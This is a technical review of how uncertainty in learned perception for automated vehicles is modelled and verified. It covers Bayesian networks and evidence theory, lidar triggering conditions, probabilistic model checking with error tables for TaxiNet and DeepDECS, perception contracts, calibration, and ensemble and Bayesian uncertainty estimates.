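Gansch and Adee represent aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty in one network with only two variables, the object in front of a camera and the output of a learned classifier. The designers expected only cars and pedestrians, but Gansch and Adee add a third state, "unknown", for any other object. They assume that 60 per cent of objects are cars, 30 per cent pedestrians and 10 per cent unknown. A table gives the probability of each output for each kind of object.

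| Actual object (probability) | "car" | "pedestrian" | "car or pedestrian" | "none" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The proportions of the three kinds of object represent aleatory uncertainty, and the "unknown" state represents ontological uncertainty. The "car or pedestrian" column represents the analysts' epistemic uncertainty. It covers the cases in which they can't tell which of the two labels the classifier would give; the classifier itself never outputs "car or pedestrian".

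The probability of the output "none" is

0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105.

Unknown objects contribute 0.07 of the 0.1105 probability that the classifier reports nothing, so when it reports nothing, there is a 63 per cent chance (0.07 / 0.1105) that the object is unknown. The calculation assumes that the camera has an object in view, so the 63 per cent does not apply to empty road.

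The "car or pedestrian" column needs a different kind of arithmetic. Ordinary probability would force the analysts to divide its weight between the two labels, perhaps half and half, although they have no grounds for any particular split. Evidence theory allows them to leave it undivided. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis, gives the formal definitions. A mass *m*(*A*) between 0 and 1 goes to each set *A* of possible answers, with nothing on the empty set and a total of 1. Two measures follow for any set *B*:

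belief(*B*) = Σ *m*(*A*) over all *A* contained in *B*,

plausibility(*B*) = Σ *m*(*A*) over all *A* that share at least one answer with *B*.

Belief is the total mass that definitely supports *B*, and plausibility also includes the mass that might support it. They are the lower and upper bounds on the probability of *B*. For the output "car", belief is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.5415. The mass on "car or pedestrian" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065, so plausibility is 0.5415 + 0.065 = 0.6065.

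In the published table, the row for unknown objects sums to only 0.9, and Gansch and Adee don't assign the remaining 0.1 to any output. The cautious repair is to assign it to the set of all three outputs, so that it could belong to any of them. Since unknown objects make up a tenth of the total, this adds 0.01 to every upper bound and doesn't change the lower bounds.

| Output | Belief | Plausibility, table as published | Plausibility, gap filled |
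|---|---|---|---|
| "car" | 0.5415 | 0.6065 | 0.6165 |
| "pedestrian" | 0.2730 | 0.3380 | 0.3480 |
| "none" | 0.1105 | 0.1105 | 0.1205 |

The probability that a "none" output comes from an unknown object also becomes a range, from 63 to 66 per cent. The missing 0.1 matters more for the output "car". The table assumes that the classifier never confidently calls an unknown object a car. This is optimistic, since Uber's software repeatedly labelled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle. If the missing 0.1 belonged in the "car" column, about 1.8 per cent of "car" outputs would come from unknown objects.

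Adee's thesis extends the method by treating "unknown" as a possible answer at every step. Mass on a set of known answers, such as "car or pedestrian", counts as epistemic uncertainty. Mass on "unknown" counts as ontological uncertainty, and mass on a set that includes both known answers and "unknown" counts as a mixture of the two. Separating them helps analysts decide whether to refine the model or replace it.

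### Finding triggering conditions in lidar data

Adee and two co-authors applied Bayesian networks to real sensor data in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023). They fitted a car with four lidars and recorded traffic, mostly on motorways around Stuttgart. Two experts drew a network of seven variables in which occlusion, truncation (an object partly out of view) and reflections affect whether the lidar system misses an object. Weather acts through the state of the road and the light. The team divided the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and used the recorded frequencies to estimate a separate set of probability tables for each cell.

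The resulting maps show fewer misses near the car and more for largely hidden objects, as one would expect. Given only the weather, occlusion, road condition or reflections, the networks predicted misses with 72 to 76 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret without the overall miss rate. If the lidar missed a quarter of all objects, for example, always predicting a detection would be right 75 per cent of the time.

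In the later study, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee and colleagues looked for what the experts had left out. They trained the network on 80 per cent of the records and used it to assess the rest. For each test record, they took the probability the network gave to what had actually happened, then calculated what share of the training records were equally or less probable. They flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its records were among the rarest 5 per cent by this measure. On average, this flagged 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

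In the run they analysed for missed objects, the experts found a possible new triggering condition in 33 of the flagged scenes, with suggestions including traffic density, vehicle size and cars loaded on a trailer. They found no explanation for 29 scenes and suspected a labelling mistake eight times. Where the data contained the necessary labels, the team changed the network and counted the flagged scenes again. A drop means that the data is less surprising under the new network.

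| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving, etc.) affects misses | +29.0% | rejected |
| Motorway or city affects misses | −4.2% | inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | inconclusive |

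This result is useful because the data led the experts to traffic density, which their first diagram had omitted. It is weaker as evidence that dense traffic causes misses. Adee and colleagues concede that a third, missing variable could be responsible, and that the test records resemble the training records too closely because both come from the same drives. The experts also judged the results without a fixed threshold. The size of the data set is unclear, since the paper gives about 20,000 records in one place and 199,645 motorway and 863 city points in another. With either figure, the study provides little evidence about city streets.

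### Can anyone supply the numbers?

A table in a Bayesian network grows exponentially with the number of parents. A detector that depends directly on ten conditions with four states each needs more than a million rows. Evidence theory can make the tables larger still, because ten possible answers form 1,023 non-empty sets that could each receive some mass. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that large networks become cumbersome and refer to techniques that reduce the work, such as ranked nodes, which replace the table with a formula over ordered states such as low, medium and high, so that the expert supplies a few weights instead of every row. Leaving out arrows between conditions and sensors that aren't directly related also makes the tables smaller. In the two-sensor example, a single table for all four triggering conditions would need 54 rows, but the largest table has nine because each sensor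 responds directly to only two of them. This saving is justified only if the omitted dependencies don't exist in reality, and someone has to defend that assumption.

Another objection is that the numbers often come from experts, who are poor at estimating probabilities. Gansch and colleagues agree, and recommend having experts draw the arrows and estimating the tables from data. This works where data are plentiful. But the usual estimate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases, so if the lidar detected all three objects recorded in a rare combination of conditions, the table would show a miss rate of zero. In the first lidar study, some cells showed abrupt zeros beside cells with much higher rates, and the experts asked for more data. Tunnel lighting was also rare in that study's records, though it may still matter for safety.

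The probability of the "unknown" state is the hardest number to defend. Adee acknowledges in the thesis that it rests on expert guesses and that no algorithm can measure it, since anything an algorithm could measure would count as epistemic uncertainty. The guess strongly affects the results. If unknown objects make up 1 per cent of the total instead of 10, and there are still twice as many cars as pedestrians, the probability that an object is unknown when the output is "none" falls from 63 to 14 per cent.

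Leaving out the "unknown" state amounts to setting its probability to zero, which is hardly credible for a public road. The other numbers are uncertain too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully characterise how often each possible input occurs in a domain as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is only an approximation. That applies to Pai's fault tree as much as to a Bayesian network. The sensible use of the "unknown" state is therefore to vary its probability and see which design decisions change. With the entries in Gansch and Adee's table, the output "none" multiplies the odds of an unknown object by about 16, whatever the starting guess. A designer could reasonably conclude that the car should not treat "none" as proof of a clear road, though the factor of 16 depends on the 0.7 in the table, which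 is also an assumption.

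## What can formal models prove when their probabilities are uncertain?

Gansch and Adee's network describes a single moment, with one object in front of one camera. Whether a car brakes in time depends on a sequence of moments, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find her in the next. Engineers model such sequences with Markov chains, then prove how likely a bad outcome is within the model.

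### Three missed frames

A *Markov chain* has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the city car, and the car brakes late if its detector misses her in three frames in a row. The states are "no misses yet", "one miss", "two misses", "late brake" and "seen". If the detector misses her in each frame with probability *p*, the chain moves one state closer to the late brake with probability *p* and otherwise to "seen". Write *x*ᵢ for the probability of a late brake after *i* misses. Then

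*x*₂ = *p*, *x*₁ = *p* · *x*₂, *x*₀ = *p* · *x*₁ = *p*³.

At a miss rate of 0.1, the car brakes late in 0.001 of these encounters.

Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, set up and solve equations of this kind for much larger models. The user writes the property to be checked in a formal logic. For a delivery robot, the formula P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9 means that the robot finishes its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9. The user can also attach quantities such as time or energy use to states and transitions, and the program computes their expected total. A model checker accounts for every possible run of the model, whereas a simulation samples only some of them.

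A *Markov decision process* adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions with their own transition probabilities, and the model checker computes the highest and lowest probability that any way of choosing could produce. This identifies the best design when the choices are the controller's, and the worst case when they represent the behaviour of the surroundings. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the controller has no direct access to the true state and must act on observations such as the detector's output. This describes a car more realistically but makes the calculations much harder.

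### Ranges and formulas

Nobody knows the detector's miss rate exactly. An *interval* Markov chain uses a range for each probability and gives the best and worst results. If the miss rate lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the probability of a late brake lies between 0.05³ = 0.000125 and 0.15³ = 0.003375, so a threefold range in the input becomes a 27-fold range in the result. In the usual version, the worst case may use a different value from the range at every step. In larger models, this can make the result more pessimistic than any fixed rate would justify, but it makes no difference here because the highest rate is the worst in every frame.

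A *parametric* Markov chain keeps the unknown probability as a symbol and gives the probability of a late brake as a formula, in this case *p*³. Engineers can then work backwards from a requirement. If a late brake may happen in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the miss rate *p* has to be at most 0.046.

Both methods assume that the chain has the right structure. This chain treats misses in successive frames as independent, which was also the weak point of Pai's calculation for no-entry signs. If the miss rate is still 0.1 overall but a miss follows a miss with probability 0.6, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. That is 36 times the figure for independent misses and more than ten times the top of the interval. The interval covered epistemic uncertainty about the miss rate, but the model left out the dependence between frames.

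Engineers who suspect such a link can model it with a second parameter *r*, the probability that a miss follows a miss. The formula becomes *p* · *r*². With *p* between 0.05 and 0.15 and *r* between 0.4 and 0.8, the result ranges from 0.008 to 0.096. With *r* at 0.6, the miss rate *p* would have to be below 0.03 per cent to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000.

### A neural network as a table of errors

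In a traditional control system, engineers typically know the probability distribution of the quantities they measure, as Pinto explains in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023). For a neural network that reads camera images, nobody can write down how the weather, the lens and millions of learned parameters combine to produce an error.

Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the network's errors. They run the network on labelled images and count how often it gives each output for each true label. This table, called a confusion matrix, replaces both the camera and the network in the Markov chain. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement, and computes how the probability of meeting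 the safety requirements changes with the detector's error rates.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. The team sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings, and measured the errors on 11,108 images from Boeing. These are the results for heading:

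| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step of the chain, the model draws an estimate from the tables, the controller picks a turn, and a simple model of the aircraft updates its position and heading. An error occurs if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

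Readers can work out the first two steps by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The controller turns it right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network often misclassifies "straight" as "left". After that turn, the aircraft is right of the line and heading right. The controller then turns it further right, past the permitted angle, with probability 0.037. The probability of this error within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 per cent.

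That figure is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong command moves the aircraft into the next band of position and heading. The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent. The method does scale well, because the size of the table depends on the number of possible outputs and not on the size of the network. PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

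The team also tried a guard that discards suspect images. Using a separate set of images, they identified patterns of network activity associated with large errors. When an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed. Accuracy on these was 76 per cent for heading, up from 70, and 66 per cent for position, up from 62. PRISM computed a lower probability of error with the guard and a very small probability of aborting. The abort probability depends heavily on the assumption that each new image passes or fails independently, which would not hold if, for example, a dirty lens spoiled all ten. Under that assumption, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

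Because the table contains estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used FACT, a tool that computes a confidence interval for the final probability from the image counts. Within two hours, it could handle a horizon of at most four steps, and even then the team had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network read none of the 2,101 left-heading images as "right", but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent. In a shorter case where the team could include the unseen errors, the interval hardly changed.

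### Designing a controller around the errors

Engineers can also use the error table to choose the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called DeepDECS. One of its two test cases is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. The other machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts whether they are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot should wait or go. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision. Among controllers that meet this requirement, the designers want those with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

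DeepDECS runs extra checks on each of the network's answers, such as whether the network's confidence, after a statistical correction, is at least 0.8, or whether the answer would stay the same if the input changed slightly. The designers then compile separate error tables for inputs that pass and inputs that fail. In the published example with the confidence check, 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs passed. The network recognised 95 per cent of the harmless situations among the inputs that passed and 50 per cent among those that failed.

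Combining the published counts with the probability of 0.25 gives the chance that the robot really is on a collision course:

| Network's answer | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|
| "collision course" | 82% | 46% |
| "clear" | 2% | 10% |

A "clear" output that fails the check is about five times as likely to be wrong as one that passes. A controller that receives the result of the check can go ahead when the output passes and wait more often when it fails.

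The designers leave the probabilities of waiting as parameters in a parametric Markov chain. For the robot, they tried every combination in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM to compute the safety and travel time of each. The best trade-offs came from using both checks, and the worst from using neither. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that an additional check can't make the best available controller worse, since a controller can ignore it. A partially observable model was an alternative, but existing tools could not handle this combination of requirements.

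The paper calls the resulting controllers "guaranteed" to meet the requirements, but this guarantee depends on the error tables, which DeepDECS treats as exact. Calinescu and colleagues class the network's errors as aleatory uncertainty because a trained network no longer changes, but the measured error rates also have epistemic uncertainty. Păsăreanu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the method, point out that DeepDECS includes no confidence intervals.

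### A table from the wrong conditions

Confidence intervals would cover only the error from having a limited number of images. In the taxiing study this error is small, with a standard error of about half a percentage point on the 67.5 per cent for straight headings. The study also assumes that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions don't change.

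Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how much this assumption matters by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark groups. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The team built a separate table for each group and computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two periods of 20 steps. They reported the worst case over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is on the line and heading straight with probability at least 0.9.

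| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table from all the images | 30.7% |

An engineer who used the pooled table would overestimate the risk in good light by a factor of ten and underestimate it in the dark by almost half. With only the bright table, the engineer could prove a risk limit of 3 per cent, but the risk after sunset would be 18 times that limit. Both calculations would be mathematically correct. The pooled model also draws the lighting afresh at every step, so it unrealistically allows changes between day and night within seconds.

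Watson and colleagues also derive a limit for journeys on which nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Suppose that, from any starting point in a given range, each stretch of the journey ends in an error with probability at most *ε*, whatever the lighting, and that the aircraft is back in the same range after each stretch it completes without error. Then the probability of an error over *k* stretches is at most

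1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With *ε* at 1 per cent and 50 stretches, this gives 39.5 per cent. The limit holds for any sequence of bright and dark periods, but it can be far above the true risk because it assumes the worst condition every time. It also requires a table for every condition that can occur. The limit doesn't apply if the aircraft taxis into fog and nobody has measured the network's errors in those conditions.

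*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) shows that the DeepDECS guarantee has the same weakness, using a similar robot. In the initial table, the network misses 4.8 per cent of collision courses, and PRISM calculates that the best controller has a 93.51 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, above the required 90. Fan and Lin then measure the errors again on inputs from later operation. The network now misses 92.3 per cent of collision courses, and the same controller's calculated chance of avoiding a collision falls to 78.78 per cent.

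These two percentages also seem to reflect a modelling mistake. If the robot waits because of a collision course and the other machine has gone when it looks again, it should be safe to proceed. Counting this case as a collision reproduces the published figures to two decimals. Without this rule, the same error tables give 98.70 and 79.13 per cent, so the change of conditions lowers the percentage by about 20 points instead of 15. PRISM could not detect such a mistake, because it computes the consequences of whatever model it is given.

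Fan and Lin also ran simulations in which they trained the network on inputs from one tiny region and then exposed it to the full range. The network was right 68.6 per cent of the time, and the robot's safety rate was 78.6 per cent. When they replaced the network with random guessing, accuracy fell to 50.1 per cent but the safety rate rose to 81.2 per cent. Random guessing still warns of half the real collisions, though its many false alarms slow the robot by making it wait. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety when one kind of error is much more dangerous than the other.

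The proposed remedy is a monitor that regularly checks the network's accuracy on recent inputs. If accuracy falls below 90 per cent, the system retrains the network, measures a new table and computes a new controller while a duplicate component keeps the robot running. This raised average safety to 90.5 per cent, which only just meets the requirement, and repair starts only after performance has dropped. The method also requires knowing whether each prediction was correct. A warehouse robot can get this information from minor bumps, but a car in traffic can't safely do the same.

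### Perception contracts

Some engineers work out how large an error the controller can tolerate instead of using error rates. The city car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If its controller brakes as soon as the estimated distance to a pedestrian falls to 25 metres, the car stops in time as long as the estimate is never more than 4 metres too long. Engineers can prove this from the braking equation without knowing anything about the detector, but they have to establish separately that the detector's errors stay within 4 metres.

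A *perception contract* generalises this. It assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state and must satisfy two conditions. *Correctness* means the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever permitted estimate it receives. *Conformance* means the real perception system always produces a permitted estimate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, where established model-checking techniques work, from the sensor and the network.

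A contract is difficult to use while driving because it starts from the true state, which the car doesn't know. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) start from the estimate instead. They work out the set of true states that could have produced it and let the controller act on the most dangerous one. If the city car's detector reports 24 metres and may overestimate by up to 4 metres, the controller behaves as if the pedestrian were 20 metres away. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if perception conforms to the contract, a safe controller exists for perfect perception, and their ranking of states by danger is correct.

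Tests of the method used a driving simulator and a cruise-control system that follows another car and stays in its lane. One network finds the car ahead and another finds the lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods made 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The other 45, in rain or fog, ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. Correction at run time kept 33 of those 45 safe, or 73 per cent, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

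The other 12 scenarios failed because perception did not conform to the sets of possible states that Miao and colleagues had learned. They had learned these sets from about 5,000 recorded pairs of true states and estimates, using a network that returns a spread of answers instead of one. In the logs of the 12 failures, they found moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set. The proof did not apply at those moments, because the controller was protecting only against states in the set.

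On test data from scenarios outside the training set, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. A drive involves hundreds of estimates. If each independently had a 91.2 per cent chance of containing the true state, the chance that 50 in a row did so would be 1 per cent. The proof therefore probably doesn't cover most of the 33 successes either. They more likely occurred because many violations were small or brief, and acting on the most dangerous state left enough margin to tolerate them.

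The steering method seems to have mattered too. Nine of the 12 failures involved one method and another method had none, although all three used the same networks and learned sets. That suggests some controllers can tolerate errors beyond the contract, but the contract provides no estimate of how often they will. Watson and colleagues criticize contracts in general for being unable to quantify a system's safety once perception violates them. An error table can be used to quantify safety in those cases, provided that someone measured it in the right conditions.

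## How does a learned component estimate its own uncertainty?

An error table gives average error rates over thousands of images, but on the road the city car's planner needs an estimate of how reliable the detector's output is for each image. Most detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each output, and DeepDECS used such a score for its confidence check. However, this score often doesn't match the probability that the output is correct.

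### From score to probability

The last layer of a classifier computes a number *z*, called a logit, for each label. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object is a pedestrian, the usual formula turns the logit into a score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. With several labels, a similar formula makes the scores add up to 1. Neither formula ensures that 95 per cent of objects scored 0.95 are pedestrians. Training raises the score of the correct label, and in a large network this can continue long after the network classifies every training image correctly. This is one plausible reason scores on new images tend to be too high.

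A detector is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of outputs scored 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that calibration can get worse even as a network makes fewer mistakes.

Engineers usually measure the gap with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score *s̄*ᵢ with its share of correct outputs *a*ᵢ:

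ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) |*s̄*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ of the *n* outputs fall into bin *i*. Suppose 600 outputs have an average score of 0.95 and 90 per cent of them are correct, while another 400 have an average score of 0.60 and 45 per cent are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A low value is not enough by itself. Overall, 72 per cent of these outputs are correct, so a detector that gave all of them a score of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its scores to tell good outputs from bad ones.

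*Temperature scaling* is the simplest correction. Engineers divide every logit by a constant *T*, which they fit on labelled data that the network did not see in training. With *T* = 2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes, but its scores better match how often it is right. In a vehicle, the method adds only one division per logit. Its weakness is that the same constant applies to every image, even if the network is overconfident at night and too cautious by day.

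### A variance for each distance

A detector also estimates quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian, where "correct" and "incorrect" are too crude. Engineers can give the network a second output, the variance *σ*², and train both outputs together. For an estimate *x̂* and a true value *x*, the quantity to minimise is

*L* = (*x̂* − *x*)² / 2*σ*² + ½ ln *σ*².

The first term is large when a big error comes with a small variance, and the second grows with the variance, so the network cannot keep the loss low by always predicting a huge variance. For an error of 1 metre, *L* is 0.50 if the standard deviation is 1 metre, 1.31 if it is 0.5 metres and 0.82 if it is 2 metres. The true error is unknown at run time, so the best the network can do is output the typical error for images of that kind.

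Suppose the detector puts a pedestrian at 24 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 7 per cent chance that she is closer than the 21 metres the car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Estimating the standard deviation takes almost no extra computation. But the detector learns to estimate it from the same training data as the distance, and it mainly represents noise in images like those. The formula does not ensure that it will be large for an image unlike any in the training data.

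### Many networks instead of one

Training normally produces one set of weights, the millions of numbers that determine a network's output, although many other sets would fit the data about as well. A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over the weights *θ*, given the training data *D*, and averages over it:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*.

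Where the data settle the answer, the plausible networks agree. Elsewhere their outputs spread out, and this spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so engineers replace it with an average over *M* sampled networks:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) ≈ (1/*M*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*ₘ).

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its samples from a single network. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Engineers leave it on after training and run the same image through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different version of the network. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks that engineers train separately from different random starting points. It needs more storage than Monte Carlo dropout because the vehicle has to store every network.

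The *Laplace approximation* starts from a finished network with weights *θ̂* and places a bell-shaped distribution around them:

*p*(*θ* | *D*) ≈ *N*(*θ̂*, *H*⁻¹).

The matrix *H* describes how steeply the training loss rises in each direction, so the distribution is narrow where a small change to the weights would make the fit much worse. Carmakers don't want to alter a network after they have tested and approved it, and this method doesn't require them to. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for detectors that describe each object with nine numbers. The standard calculation needs a separate backward run through the network for every number, or 450 runs for 50 objects. Zhang and colleagues instead perturb the weights *k* times and compare the outputs, which takes *k* + 1 forward runs however many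 objects there are.

An *evidential network* needs only one run. For each of *K* labels it outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, which is zero or more, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

*α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1, *S* = Σ *α*ₖ, *p*ₖ = *α*ₖ / *S*, *u* = *K* / *S*.

Here *p*ₖ is the average probability of label *k*, and *u* is the remaining uncertainty. With two labels and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and *u* is 1. With 99 units of evidence for each label, the probabilities are still 0.5 but *u* is 0.01, a difference that an ordinary score of 0.5 doesn't show.

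This is difficult because training images come with labels but not with correct amounts of evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that minimising a loss on such labels does not reward a network for representing this second level of uncertainty faithfully. The problem is worse in detection, because nearly everything in an image is background. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), earlier work by Durasov and colleagues found that this imbalance leaves the usual evidential training underconfident about real objects.

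### What the extra runs cost

In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed dropout and an ensemble on a camera-based detector. The detector's encoder extracts features from the image, and its decoder turns those features into objects. All versions shared one encoder, and the times below cover only the decoder.

| Method | Runs per image | Decoder time | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
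| Ordinary detector | 1 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout, five samples in parallel | 5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble of five, one after another | 5 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |

Five samples of dropout, run one after another, would also take about 53 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the extra 43 milliseconds add about 0.6 metres to the stopping distance, which is tolerable. Keeping up with the camera is harder, because at 30 images per second a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, before the ensemble's decoders have finished with the last one. Running the decoders in parallel would save time but take more memory. Five completely separate detectors would multiply the encoder's work as well. Yang and colleagues used a workstation graphics card, which may be faster than the computer in a car.

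An ensemble can be worth the extra computation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests driving models on recorded data and weights their errors by uncertainty. The resulting metric had a correlation with actual driving performance of 0.69 when the uncertainty came from dropout and 0.80 when it came from an ensemble. The paper still recommends dropout for larger models because it is more efficient.

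### Two ways to get 0.5

Several samples also make it possible to ask why the detector is uncertain. Kendall and Gal popularised the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in computer vision in 2017, and the usual way to calculate it relies on entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

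*H*[*y* | *x*] = E[*H*[*y* | *x*, *θ*]] + *I*[*y*; *θ* | *x*].

The *expected entropy* on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, and engineers interpret it as aleatory uncertainty. The *mutual information* *I* measures how much the networks disagree, and engineers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three ensemble members estimate the probability that a dark shape is a pedestrian.

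| Members' outputs | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

In the second row, the outputs 0.95 and 0.05 each have an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the average is (0.286 + 1 + 0.286) / 3 = 0.52 bits. The remaining 0.48 bits come from disagreement.

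When all three members output 0.5, the image appears ambiguous, and more training images of the same kind will probably not help. An engineer would look for better information, such as a thermal camera, radar or a method that combines several successive frames. When the members disagree, the training data seem insufficient to determine the answer, so the engineer would collect and label more images like this one and retrain the detector. The car should be cautious in both cases because there may be a person in the road, so the distinction is more useful to the people who improve the detector than to the car at that moment.

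The size of each part depends on the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) objects that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance, and splits the variance instead:

Var[*y*] = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var[*p*].

For the members that disagree, this gives 0.25 = 0.115 + 0.135, so the epistemic share is 54 per cent instead of 48 per cent for the same three outputs.

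### Existence, label and position

Unlike a classifier, which is given an object to label, a detector has to find the objects first, so it can be uncertain about whether something is there, what it is and where it is. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that labelling and localisation can fail independently, so a score of 0.99 for "pedestrian" doesn't mean the box is in the right place.

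For detectors, engineers replace accuracy in the ECE formula with precision, the share of detections that match a real object, and call the result D-ECE. Because D-ECE is an average, it can hide local problems. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that one detector's calibration error increased towards the edges of the image, where someone stepping off the kerb may first appear.

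A missed pedestrian is a more serious problem because the detector produces no score for her. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector makes 800 detections, each with a score of 0.9. If 720 of these detections are correct, the D-ECE is zero, although the detector missed 280 people. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists the neglect of misses among the flaws that Kuzucu and colleagues identified in the standard tests. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) calculates its score over all the labelled objects instead of all the detections, which includes misses but leaves out false alarms.

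The labels aren't complete either. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed four standard data sets, including the driving sets KITTI and Cityscapes, and found objects that the original labels left out. The test counts a false alarm if a detector finds one of these objects, but doesn't count a miss if the detector fails to find it.

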